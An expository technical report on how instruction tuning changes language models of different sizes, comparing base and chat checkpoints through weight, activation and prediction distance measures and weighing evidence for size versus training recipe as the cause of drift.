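# How much instruction tuning changes a language model at different sizes, and in which layers

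## Base models, chat models and three ways to measure the distance between them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, usually billions of them, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The checkpoint, or saved set of weights, at the end of this phase is the *base model*. It continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may respond to a question by repeating it or making up more questions.

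In the second phase, *post-training*, developers train the base model further to produce a *chat model*, which some label "instruct" or "it". Instruction tuning is post-training meant to make the model follow instructions. Most released chat models have also had other kinds of post-training, and an outsider with only the base and chat checkpoints cannot separate the stages.

Many developers release a *family* of models under one name at several sizes. Meta released Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), with a base model and a chat model at each size. Researchers can then measure the difference between each chat model and its base, called *drift*, and ask whether it is smaller in larger models and which layers change most. One view is that drift shrinks with size, and *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gaps in larger models. The rival view is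 that the *recipe* determines drift. The recipe is the data, objectives, learning rate, number of steps and order of stages in post-training. The few published measurements mostly stop at about 8 billion parameters and rarely hold the recipe fixed while size varies. Researchers also measure drift in different places (the weights, the internal activations or the predictions), so this report defines the three measures before giving results.

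### What a base model and its chat model share

A chat model has the same architecture as its base model, with the same layers and matrix shapes. Its training starts from the base model's weights, whereas pretraining started from random ones. Lin and colleagues describe the usual two stages of this further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the answers in instruction–answer pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model scores the first model's answers, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. Some also add distillation, in which a small model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

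All of these methods work by adding small updates to the weights. The *weight delta* is a chat matrix minus the corresponding base matrix, or the net change from all stages combined. It doesn't show the individual updates, so a long training run whose updates largely cancel leaves a small delta.

Inside, both models are stacks of layers. Each token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. In a Llama model the layer's attention block comes first and gathers information from earlier positions, using four matrices (the query, key, value and output projections). The MLP block, or feed-forward block, then works on each position separately with three more (gate, up and down). A short normalisation vector rescales the stream on its way into each block. Writing h for the residual stream that enters a layer:

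- a = h + Attention(norm(h))
- new h = a + MLP(norm(a))

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) calls this a sequential design. In the parallel design of models such as Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks both read the same h, and the layer adds up their outputs. In both designs each layer adds to the stream, so a difference between base and chat model that enters at layer 3 will usually still be there, in some form, at layer 30. A large activation difference at a given depth therefore does not show that the weights at that depth changed much.

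The shared starting point also makes it meaningful to subtract one model's weights from the other's. Reordering the neurons of an MLP block doesn't change the function it computes, provided the matrices on both sides are reordered to match. There is therefore no reason to expect the weights of two separately trained networks to line up entry by entry. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the neurons in one MLP block of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the chat model fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002. Post-training evidently leaves the neurons in their original order. The test also shows that weight distance can be misleading, since two blocks that behave identically can have very different weights.

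### Distances between weights

Let B be a weight matrix of the base model, C the same matrix in the chat model, and D = C − B the weight delta. The Frobenius norm, ‖B‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Three measures are in use:

- relative weight change: ε = ‖D‖ / ‖B‖
- cosine similarity: cos = ⟨B, C⟩ / (‖B‖ · ‖C‖)
- gap ratio: σ = Σ|D| / (Σ|B| + Σ|C|)

Here ⟨B, C⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and Σ runs over all entries. Wang reports ε and the cosine, and Wu and colleagues report σ. Identical matrices give ε = 0, σ = 0 and a cosine of 1. ε has no upper limit, while σ cannot exceed 1 and approaches it when one matrix is much larger in magnitude than the other. The cosine does not depend on magnitude, so it is still 1 when one matrix is exactly double the other.

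Converting between them takes an assumption. Suppose the delta is orthogonal to the base weights, meaning ⟨B, D⟩ = 0. Then ⟨B, C⟩ = ‖B‖², and by Pythagoras ‖C‖ = ‖B‖ · √(1 + ε²), which gives

cos = 1 / √(1 + ε²).

An ε of 0.045 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9990, and an ε of 0.11 to 0.9940. Assuming that the delta is orthogonal to B is a reasonable default, since two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly orthogonal. A delta that points partly along B gives a higher cosine for the same ε. Because the cosine depends on the square of ε, the differences of interest appear only in the third and fourth decimals. A cosine of 0.99 is compatible with a relative weight change of 14 per cent, although it sounds close to identical.

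σ depends on how the change is spread over the entries. If the entries of the delta have a distribution of the same shape as the weights, only narrower, then Σ|D| / Σ|B| is also about ε. For small changes, Σ|C| is close to Σ|B|, so σ ≈ ε/2. If a few entries change a lot and the rest hardly at all, σ is below ε/2.

A matrix with four entries is enough to check all this. Take the base matrix B with rows (4, −2) and (1, 2). Its squared entries add up to 25, so ‖B‖ = 5, and its absolute entries add up to 9. Let post-training add a delta D with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.1). The squares add up to 0.25, so ‖D‖ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5/5 = 0.1. The products of matching entries are 0.8, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel, so the delta is orthogonal to B. The chat matrix has rows (4.2, −1.6) and (1.2, 1.9), and its norm is √25.25. The cosine is 25 / (5 × √25.25) = 0.9950, as the formula predicts. The absolute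 entries of D add up to 0.9 and those of C to 8.9, so σ = 0.9 / 17.9 = 0.050, half of ε. Two other chat matrices at the same ε show how far the measures can part:

| Change to the base matrix | Chat matrix, by rows | ε | Cosine | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, orthogonal to B | (4.2, −1.6), (1.2, 1.9) | 0.100 | 0.9950 | 0.050 |
| One entry only | (4.5, −2), (1, 2) | 0.100 | 0.9985 | 0.027 |
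| Every entry 10 per cent larger | (4.4, −2.2), (1.1, 2.2) | 0.100 | 1.0000 | 0.048 |

Like shuffling, rescaling can make these measures misleading. Multiplying the entries of a normalisation vector by arbitrary factors and dividing the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors doesn't change what the layer computes. When Wang did this to the attention blocks of three chat models, their ε against the base rose by a factor of 7 to 23, while the cosine fell only to between 0.94 and 0.97.

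### Absolute norms and averages

Dividing by ‖B‖ is necessary because an absolute norm is unsuitable for comparing models of different sizes. The Frobenius norm grows with the number of entries in a matrix. If post-training shifts every weight by 0.001, the delta has a norm of about 4.1 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and about 8.2 for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, even though the individual weights have moved equally far. Typical weight magnitudes also differ between models. A ratio such as ε or σ removes both problems.

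The averaging method also affects the result. Llama 3.1 8B has 291 tensors (matrices and vectors) by Wang's count, and any single figure for the model has to combine them. Wang computes ε for every tensor in a layer, takes the plain mean, then averages over layers. Each Llama layer has seven matrices and two normalisation vectors, so a vector with 4,096 entries counts as much as a matrix with 16.8 million. If the seven matrices move by ε = 0.01 and the two vectors by 0.20, the mean over tensors is (7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.20) / 9 = 0.052. Weighting each tensor by its number of parameters gives 0.010, which is also correct but about a fifth as large, because the vectors contain so few of the parameters.

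Another option is to join all the entries of a layer into one long vector and compute a single value from it. Wang tried this for the cosine and found that it agrees with the plain mean for the Mistral and Qwen models, whose tensors all move by similar amounts, but not for families whose tensors move unevenly. Published means need some caution even where the method is supposedly the same. For Mistral 7B v0.3, Wang gives a mean ε of 0.006 in the main results and 0.016 in an appendix that presents it as the same quantity. The values for the other two pairs that appear in both places also differ.

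### Distances between activations

Unlike weights, activations depend on the input, so we compare them by giving both models the same tokens and recording the residual stream after each layer. Let x and y be the base and chat models' vectors, respectively, at the same position and layer. The *relative residual difference*, ‖y − x‖ / ‖x‖, reflects any change in length or direction, while the cosine between x and y reflects only changes in direction.

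Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks, including networks that share neither starting weights nor width. Stack the base model's vectors for n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the chat model's as the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

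CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two tables that each list the similarity between every pair of inputs in one model. CKA is therefore the cosine between these two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

*Procrustes distance* starts from the same centred matrices. Billa's version scales X and Y to norm 1, rotates Y (reflections allowed) to bring it as close as possible to X, and takes the norm of the remaining difference. The distance is 0 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and √2 if they have essentially nothing in common.

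Both measures ignore rotation, uniform scaling and any constant vector that post-training adds to every input. This is useful for comparing networks from separate training runs, but it can hide differences between a base model and its chat model, because each layer's weights read particular directions of the residual stream. Rotating the stream without adjusting the weights that read it makes the model fail, yet CKA stays at 1. Both measures also miss a constant shift, perhaps one that makes every answer more polite. The cosine detects the rotation and the shift, but it compares vectors one by one, so it doesn't measure whether the relations between inputs survived. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) pairs the cosine with CKA for this reason.

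Very large activations distort several of these measures. In some models, one or two dimensions of the residual stream have values far larger than all the others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, and in models with such extreme values, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers.

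An invented case shows the effect. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions. The first is +100 or −100 depending on the input, and the other 999 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The base and chat models agree perfectly on the first dimension and are unrelated on the rest. With enough inputs, the relative residual difference and the Procrustes distance are both about 0.43, and the cosine is about 0.91. CKA is 0.99999 because it squares the variances, so the first dimension outweighs the other 999 combined by a factor of about 100,000, and the changes in those 999 barely lower the score.

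Researchers handle this by removing the dimensions or positions that cause it. For Gemma models, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) sets the largest dimension to zero before computing cosines. The first token of a text is often the cause. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the vectors of a text gave cosines of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, until the researchers left out the first position. Averages over a text also depend on its length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes a comparison of programming languages, using the same model and the same 164 problems, in which Python looked unusually similar to the others by averaged cosine but unusually dissimilar by CKA.

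*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the ordinary estimate of CKA is too high on small samples, which an unbiased version corrects. Billa uses 290 probe texts, fewer than the number of hidden dimensions in any current chat model of ordinary size.

### Distances between predictions

The output a user sees starts as a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary. Lin and colleagues compare these probabilities between the base and chat models. The chat model first answers a query by greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, the base model then takes the query and the chat model's answer so far as input and computes its own probabilities for the next token.

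The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions in full. With p(t) for the chat model's probability of token t and q(t) for the base model's,

KL = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)).

KL divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q changes the value, so a KL figure means little without its direction. *Top-token agreement* is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. The *base rank*, η, is the rank the base model gives the chat model's token. Lin and colleagues use it to class positions as unshifted (η = 1), marginal (η = 2 or 3) or shifted (η above 3). The share of unshifted positions equals top-token agreement on the chat model's answers. Lin and colleagues also record the base model's probability for the chat model's token, which falls towards 0 as the two models' predictions diverge.

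These measures can give very different results. If the chat model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the base model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the chat model gives them 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the top token stays the same but the divergence is 0.46. Base rank also leaves out how probable a token is. The fourth-ranked token may have a probability of 20 per cent where many continuations are plausible, and almost zero where one token is nearly certain.

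Another problem with letting the base model read the chat model's answer is that it raises agreement. Once the answer has opened like an assistant's, the base model has a good example to continue, but it might never have opened that way on its own. If positions were independent, even 95 per cent agreement would give only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 tokens without a disagreement.

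### How to measure Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B

Someone who wants to know whether drift falls with size in Llama 2 could proceed like this.

1. Obtain the six checkpoints, a base and a chat model at each size, and confirm that the tensors of each pair match in name and shape.
2. Load one pair of tensors at a time, convert both to 32-bit numbers, as Wang does, and subtract. The 70B model takes about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, but this step never needs more than one pair in memory. Note the precision of the files. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values lie 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart, so a smaller change in a weight either disappears or shows up as a full step.
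3. For each pair, store the sums of squares of B, C and D, the sums of their absolute values, and the number of entries. Accumulate the sums in 64-bit precision. Everything else follows from these seven numbers, including the cosine, since ⟨B, C⟩ = (‖B‖² + ‖C‖² − ‖D‖²) / 2.
4. Report ε, σ and the cosine for each kind of matrix, with the normalisation vectors apart, and give both the mean over tensors and the mean over parameters. The three sizes have different numbers of layers, so plot the values against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total.
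5. Choose the texts. One set should be ordinary prose that all six models read. The other should be instructions (Lin and colleagues use 1,000), with each chat model's own greedy answers. Chat models expect special markers around a user's turn, and the base model may never have seen them, so decide whether to include them and do the same at every size. More than one kind of text is advisable: Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed CKA on four collections and found relatively low agreement between the scores from encyclopedia text and those from school mathematics.
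6. Run both models of a pair on identical tokens and record the residual stream after every layer. Leave out the first position. Compute the relative residual difference, the cosine, unbiased CKA and Procrustes distance, then set the largest dimensions to zero and compute them again.
7. From the same runs, record the KL divergence, the top-token agreement and the base rank at each position. Average them by position in the answer as well as overall, because long answers would otherwise dominate.
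8. Resample the texts and repeat steps 6 and 7 to see how much the activation and prediction results depend on them. Resampling does nothing about the number of models. There are only three sizes, and three unrelated numbers fall in descending order one time in six.

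## The case that larger models in a family change less

The clearest statement that drift shrinks with size is in an appendix to *Shadow-FT*. To improve the fine-tuning of chat models, Wu and colleagues train the base model on the new data and add the resulting weight update to the chat model. This makes sense only if the two models' weights are close, so they computed the gap ratio σ for released pairs and found an average of 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B. They report σ below 0.03 for paired models in the main text and below 0.05 in the appendix, which covers more pairs. There they add that "the larger the LLMs, the smaller the gaps".

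The evidence for that claim is a chart of average σ values. Wu and colleagues don't tabulate the values or fit a trend to them, and their only control is matching each chat model with its own base. Some pairs that would test the claim aren't public. For example, Wu and colleagues note that no base model is available for Qwen3-32B.

### Eight pairs from four developers

The table below lists Wang's numbers for the eight pairs in the main results, grouped by family. The last column gives a second set of means, from an appendix to the same paper.

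| Pair | Mean ε | Range of ε over layers | Cosine | Mean ε in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.991–0.995 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | above 0.999 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.998 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 | – |
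| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.998–0.999 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.016 |

At first sight, this supports the claim well. The change in the Llama models falls from 0.156 to 0.110 to 0.045 as model size increases, and the smallest Qwen model changed three to four times as much as the two larger ones. The two largest changes are in the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter pairs, and the smallest is in a 7-billion-parameter pair. Wang lists model scale first among the factors associated with the size of the change.

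The Llama sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a different generation from the two Llama 3.2 models, so the drop from 0.110 to 0.045 reflects a different training recipe as well as a different size. Gemma 2 and Mistral appear at one size each, which leaves only Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 for comparing sizes within a family. In Llama 3.2, the amount of change falls from 1B to 3B. In Qwen2.5, it falls from 0.5B to 3B, then rises by about a third from 3B to 7B.

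Across all eight pairs, regardless of family, the rank correlation between size and ε is about −0.5. If size and ε were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would still appear about one time in five. Something besides size clearly affects ε too, since Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same mean ε although the Llama model is 16 times larger.

Still, the relative weight change ε falls with size at roughly the same rate in both families. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, ε falls by a factor of 3 while size grows by a factor of 14, so ε is proportional to size raised to the power −0.42. For the two Llama 3.2 models, the exponent is −0.38. If the exponent is −0.4 for both families, a model ten times larger would have an ε about 2.5 times smaller. Llama 3.1 8B has an ε of 0.045, so Llama 3.1 70B would have an ε of about 0.019. This extrapolation relies on only two slopes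 from five models, but anyone with the two 70B checkpoints could test it.

### How far to trust the means

The appendix figures come from a check on whether averaging hides a few tensors that moved much more than the rest. All three differ from the main results by more than rounding could explain. Mistral's 0.016 is higher than the main table's value for any of its layers, and Qwen2.5 3B's 0.007 is lower than the value for any of that model's layers. The discrepancies go in both directions, so no common correction would remove them. A different selection of tensors might explain them, but Wang doesn't mention one.

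For Llama 3.2 1B, the cosines are more consistent with the appendix's ε of 0.122 than with the other value, 0.156. If the delta is orthogonal to the base weights, an ε of 0.122 corresponds to a cosine of 0.993, in the middle of the reported range, while 0.156 corresponds to 0.988, which is lower than the cosine of any layer in the model. The larger value could still be right if part of the delta only rescales the base weights, because the cosine ignores rescaling.

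Wu and colleagues' figures point the same way, but only roughly. Their σ for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.016, is 0.36 times Wang's ε. The factor would be 0.5 if the change were spread evenly and both had averaged in the same way, so at least one of those conditions fails. Multiplying the Llama 3.2 1B values of 0.156 and 0.122 by 0.36 gives a σ of 0.055, which is above the ceiling of 0.05 in *Shadow-FT*, and 0.043, which is below it. This comparison is relevant only if the ceiling covers Llama 3.2 1B, which Wu and colleagues do fine-tune.

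These differences are as large as some of the effects. With the appendix value, the decrease from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B shrinks from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 1.1, and the exponent changes from −0.38 to about −0.1. In Qwen2.5, the decrease from 0.5B to 3B grows to a factor of 6, but the increase from 3B to 7B also grows, to a factor of 2. The smallest model in each family has the largest relative change whichever figures one uses, but the estimated rate of decrease and the extrapolation to 70B do not hold up when the figures change.

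### Above 8 billion parameters

Wang gives 0.052 for Llama 2 7B, but a literature search found no published ε or σ for Llama 2 at 13B or 70B, for an individual Qwen3 pair, or for any Gemma pair above 2B. The stated reason for stopping at 8B is that validation at 70B needs datacentre hardware. That hardware is needed to run the models, but not to subtract their weights.

Several papers come close to testing whether larger models change less. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) plots the weight differences between paired models at six sizes from 1.5B to 70B to find the modules that matter for reasoning. The attention output projection shifts most, especially at 70B. The comparison uses absolute distances, which grow with the size of the matrices, so this result doesn't establish that larger models change more.

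*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) plots the norms of the deltas for a range of Qwen models. For Llama, it scales the post-training delta of Llama 3 70B by different factors and adds it to the base weights of Llama 3.1 70B. Benchmark scores rise and then fall as the factor grows. The experiment shows that a delta at 70B can be transferred to a closely related base model, but the curves don't measure the delta's size, because a factor of 1 means the full delta whatever its norm.

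The richest material on Llama 2 comes from research on compression. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model would like to store the base weights once and each delta in as little space as possible. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduces every entry of a delta to its sign, multiplied by a single scale for each matrix, which is initially the mean absolute value of that matrix's delta. It then tunes the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the chat model on ordinary web text.

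That mean absolute value, multiplied by the number of entries, is the numerator of σ, so anyone who compresses the 70B delta in this way has already computed most of what is needed to test the size claim. However, Liu and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores. The table gives their scores on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Llama 2 | Test | Base model | Chat model | One-bit delta | One-bit delta, tuned scales |
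|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 45.0 |
| 13B | TruthfulQA | 36.9 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 43.5 |
| 70B | TruthfulQA | 44.8 | 52.8 | 41.6 | 51.4 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 13.6 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| 13B | GSM8K | 22.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 52.7 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 48.8 |

With tuned scales, the compressed models stay close to the originals at every size. They lose less than 0.1 points on MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10. This is strong evidence that chat deltas contain a lot of redundant detail, but not that the detail becomes more redundant in larger models. On TruthfulQA, the one-bit delta with untuned scales preserves about a third of the chat model's gain at 7B and two thirds at 13B, while at 70B the compressed model scores below the base model. With tuned scales, it preserves over 90 per cent of the gain at 7B and 13B, and 82 per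 cent at 70B. GSM8K results are harder to interpret at 70B because the chat model scores lower than its base, so losing part of the delta could raise the score.

These results also don't measure the delta's norm. Multiplying a delta by ten multiplies each scale by ten but doesn't change the signs. If the entries follow a bell curve, the compression error is about 60 per cent of the delta's norm, whatever that norm is. A smaller norm makes the same percentage error smaller in absolute terms, and probably less harmful, but the scores don't isolate this effect from the other differences between a 7B and a 70B model.

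Liu and colleagues compress the delta by a factor of 10.9 at 7B, 12.5 at 13B and 15.4 at 70B. The factor rises because they compress only the matrices inside the layers and leave the token embeddings and the output matrix, which take up a smaller share of a larger model, at full precision. The rise is therefore not evidence that larger models change in simpler ways. The same thing happens in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025), which refines the method with a separate scale for each row or column and reaches a factor of 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.2 for Qwen3 14B. The compressed file for the Llama model takes 2.97 GB, and its embedding and output matrices, at 16 bits per entry, would account for 2.1 GB of that.

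One comparison gives some support to the claim that larger models change less. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) compresses a delta to the same total size as BitDelta but gives some parts more bits than others. Averaged over a set of fine-tuned models, it beats BitDelta by 3.9 points at 7B and 2.6 points at 13B, so BitDelta's cruder compression seems to do less harm in the larger models. However, the two sets include different code models. In the same tests, BitDelta works almost without loss on chat models but clearly damages models trained for mathematics or code, which suggests that the purpose of the training also affects how well a delta compresses.

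### Why a larger model might need a smaller change

There is a simple reason to expect ε to fall with width. Suppose post-training has to change the output of a base matrix B, with n rows and n columns, by a fraction r for one input x. The smallest delta that does so has the norm r · ‖Bx‖ / ‖x‖. If the entries of B are unrelated to x, ‖Bx‖ is about ‖B‖ · ‖x‖ / √n, and dividing the norm of the delta by ‖B‖ gives

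ε ≈ r / √n.

In a wider matrix, more entries contribute to each output, so each entry can change less and still produce the same change in the output. Doubling the width lowers the necessary ε by a factor of 1.4. This is the best argument for the claim that larger models change less, because it concerns the length of the delta itself.

However, the formula fits the Qwen2.5 measurements poorly. The residual stream has 896 dimensions in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B, so the formula predicts that ε will fall by a factor of 1.5, but in Wang's main table it falls by a factor of 4. The formula also predicts a fall from the 3B to the 7B model, but ε rises. For Llama 3.2, the predicted factor of 1.2 lies between the 1.4 in Wang's main table and the 1.1 in the appendix. Moreover, the formula gives only the smallest change that would be enough, and a long post-training run may make a larger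 one.

The arguments from before 2025 concern other properties of the delta. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues studied the *intrinsic dimension* of fine-tuning. To measure it, one freezes the base weights and trains only d numbers, which a fixed random matrix maps to changes in all the model's weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that recovers most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, usually 90 per cent. They found that larger pretrained models have a lower intrinsic dimension.

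Intrinsic dimension is a count of directions. A delta that needs only 200 directions can be as long as one that needs 20,000, so a lower intrinsic dimension is compatible with any ε. The result helped inspire low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers train a small add-on to each matrix instead of the matrix itself. Later measurements suggest that ordinary chat deltas do not have a low rank. When Liu and colleagues replaced the delta of Llama 2 7B Chat with a rank-16 approximation, the GSM8K score fell from 22.7 to 5.1, well below the base model's score. At rank 128, which takes as much memory as the one-bit version, the score was 11.8.

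Wang tried the same on three sizes of Qwen2.5. On average, storing a low-rank approximation with 5 per cent error took 1.22 times the space of the original layer at 0.5B, 1.18 times at 3B and 1.20 times at 7B, so the deltas showed no sign of becoming simpler with size. This doesn't refute the 2020 result, because a random direction through all the weights of a model usually changes every matrix at full rank, but it does mean that one can't infer the intrinsic dimension from the rank of a released delta.

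Model merging provides another argument that larger models change less. To merge several fine-tuned models, researchers combine their deltas and add the result to the shared base. Yadav and colleagues reported in 2024 that this works better with larger models. Smaller deltas in larger models would help explain this, because they would interfere with each other less. But large deltas can also combine well if they point in unrelated directions, and a larger model has more such directions. Results also depend on the merging method, even at a fixed model size. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merged specialists in instruction following, mathematics and code, all fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. It weighted each attention head and MLP neuron by its estimated contribution to the skill in question and got the best average results among the methods compared.

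The argument from dropped entries comes closest to measuring the length of a delta. Yu and colleagues introduced a method called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so that the expected output of every neuron stays the same. Larger models, they found, tolerate a higher p. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, later worked out when the method breaks down. Let c be the contribution that one input makes to a neuron through the delta, that is, the delta entry multiplied by the input's activation. Dropping entries at random adds an error to the neuron's output, and the standard deviation of this error is

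√(p / (1 − p)) · √(Σc²),

where the sum runs over all the inputs to the neuron. The first factor is 3 at p = 0.90 and about 10 at p = 0.99. The second is proportional to the delta, so halving every entry halves the error. Put another way, a delta half as large can lose 97.3 per cent of its entries for the same error that the original suffers at 90 per cent.

Deng and colleagues confirmed this link with BERT, a small language model from 2018. They fine-tuned it to judge whether a film review is positive, then dropped 99 per cent of the delta. Accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 51, about the same as guessing. When they penalised large deltas during fine-tuning, accuracy after dropping the same share was 88 per cent. The model was the same size in both cases, so its tolerance for dropping must have come from the training. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining, by dividing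 the surviving entries by a better number than 1 − p.

If larger chat models tolerate more dropping, smaller deltas and greater width are both possible reasons. When the contributions to a neuron mostly have the same sign, their total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the error grows only with the square root of that number. Doubling the width then allows p to rise from 0.90 to 0.947 with no change in ε or in the error relative to the delta's own effect.

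## The case that the training recipe matters more than size

Size alone can't explain how much a model changes. Even among Wang's eight pairs, Qwen2.5 7B changed more than Qwen2.5 3B, and Qwen2.5 0.5B changed as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 may contain a larger exception. The web page for modeldelta, a tool that computes weight deltas, lists Gemma 2 9B as its example of a chat model in the highest band of relative weight change, above 12 per cent. That is at least 2.4 times Wang's ε for Gemma 2 2B.

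This evidence is weak because one developer wrote the tool, nobody appears to have reviewed it, and its page gives no exact figure for the 9B pair. A search found no second measurement. The other examples on the page allow a partial check against Wang's figures. modeldelta puts Qwen below 1.5 per cent and Llama 3.1 between 1.5 and 5 per cent, which roughly fits Wang's results for the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It also puts Mistral between 1.5 and 5 per cent. Wang's main table gives 0.6 per cent for Mistral 7B v0.3, but the appendix gives 1.6 per cent, which would fit, so the tool may well be right about Mistral.

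Another exception comes from a different measure. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares the directions in which the base and chat models' weight matrices act most strongly. For each matrix, it takes the 256 leading left singular vectors, which span the part of the output space that the matrix amplifies most, and computes the angles between the base model's subspace and the chat model's. The score is the mean cosine of the three largest angles in the three layers where that mean is lowest, averaged over the kinds of matrix. A score of 1 means the subspaces coincide. Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.823 and Qwen2.5 14B scores 0.632, so the larger model's weights rotated further.

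However, this score probably penalises large models. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers and Qwen2.5 7B has 28, so the 14B model's worst three layers are drawn from a larger set. Wider matrices also have more singular values within a similar range. When the 256th and 257th are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can swap them and produce a large angle. The 14B model could therefore score lower than the 7B model even if its ε were smaller.

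*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) studies how models handle repeated text and scores the reliability of the mechanism involved on a logarithmic scale. Between the base and chat versions of Gemma, the score changes by −0.099 at 2B, −0.015 at 9B and −0.549 at 27B. The largest model changed most, so these results give no sign that the change shrinks steadily as models grow. They describe the behaviour of one mechanism, however, and have little bearing on the weights as a whole.

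### Same size, different generation

Comparing successive generations of a model at about the same size gives better evidence that the recipe matters. Wang made three such comparisons.

| Family | Older pair | ε | Newer pair | ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma 1 2B | 0.610 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 | 12.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.140 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 | 23.3 |
| Llama | Llama 2 7B | 0.052 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 1.15 |

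The differences in the Gemma and Mistral rows are much larger than those the size trend produces. If ε is proportional to size to the power −0.4, as the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 pairs in the main table suggest, a model would have to be more than 500 times larger for ε to fall by a factor of 12. Using the appendix value of 0.016 for Mistral 7B v0.3 lowers the Mistral ratio from 23 to about 9, which is still large.

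Post-training may not be the only cause of these differences, because the base models changed between generations too. Wang acknowledges that differences in architecture and data confound the comparison. The value for Gemma 1 is also suspiciously high. If the delta is orthogonal to the base weights, an ε of 0.610 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.85. Google may have trained the chat model from a checkpoint other than the base model it released, in which case the delta includes differences in pretraining. The Llama row shows that a new recipe needn't change ε much.

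Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 base models on text heavy in code or mathematics. This moved them much further from their base models than chat training moved Qwen2.5 7B. Wang reports a cosine of 0.9997 between Qwen2.5 7B and its chat model. For the Coder models, the cosine with the base is 0.637 at 7B, 0.752 at 3B and 0.704 at 1.5B. For Math at 1.5B, it is 0.526.

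The values of ε printed beside these cosines seem to mix two definitions, so the cosines are safer to use. When two matrices have the same norm, ε = √(2(1 − cos)), which gives about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.85 for the three Coder models and 0.97 for Math. Coder 7B therefore moved more than 50 times as far as the chat model of the same size. Continued pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning, so chat recipes are unlikely to differ from each other by this much. Still, the largest Coder model moved the furthest of the three, which does not fit a general rule that larger models change less.

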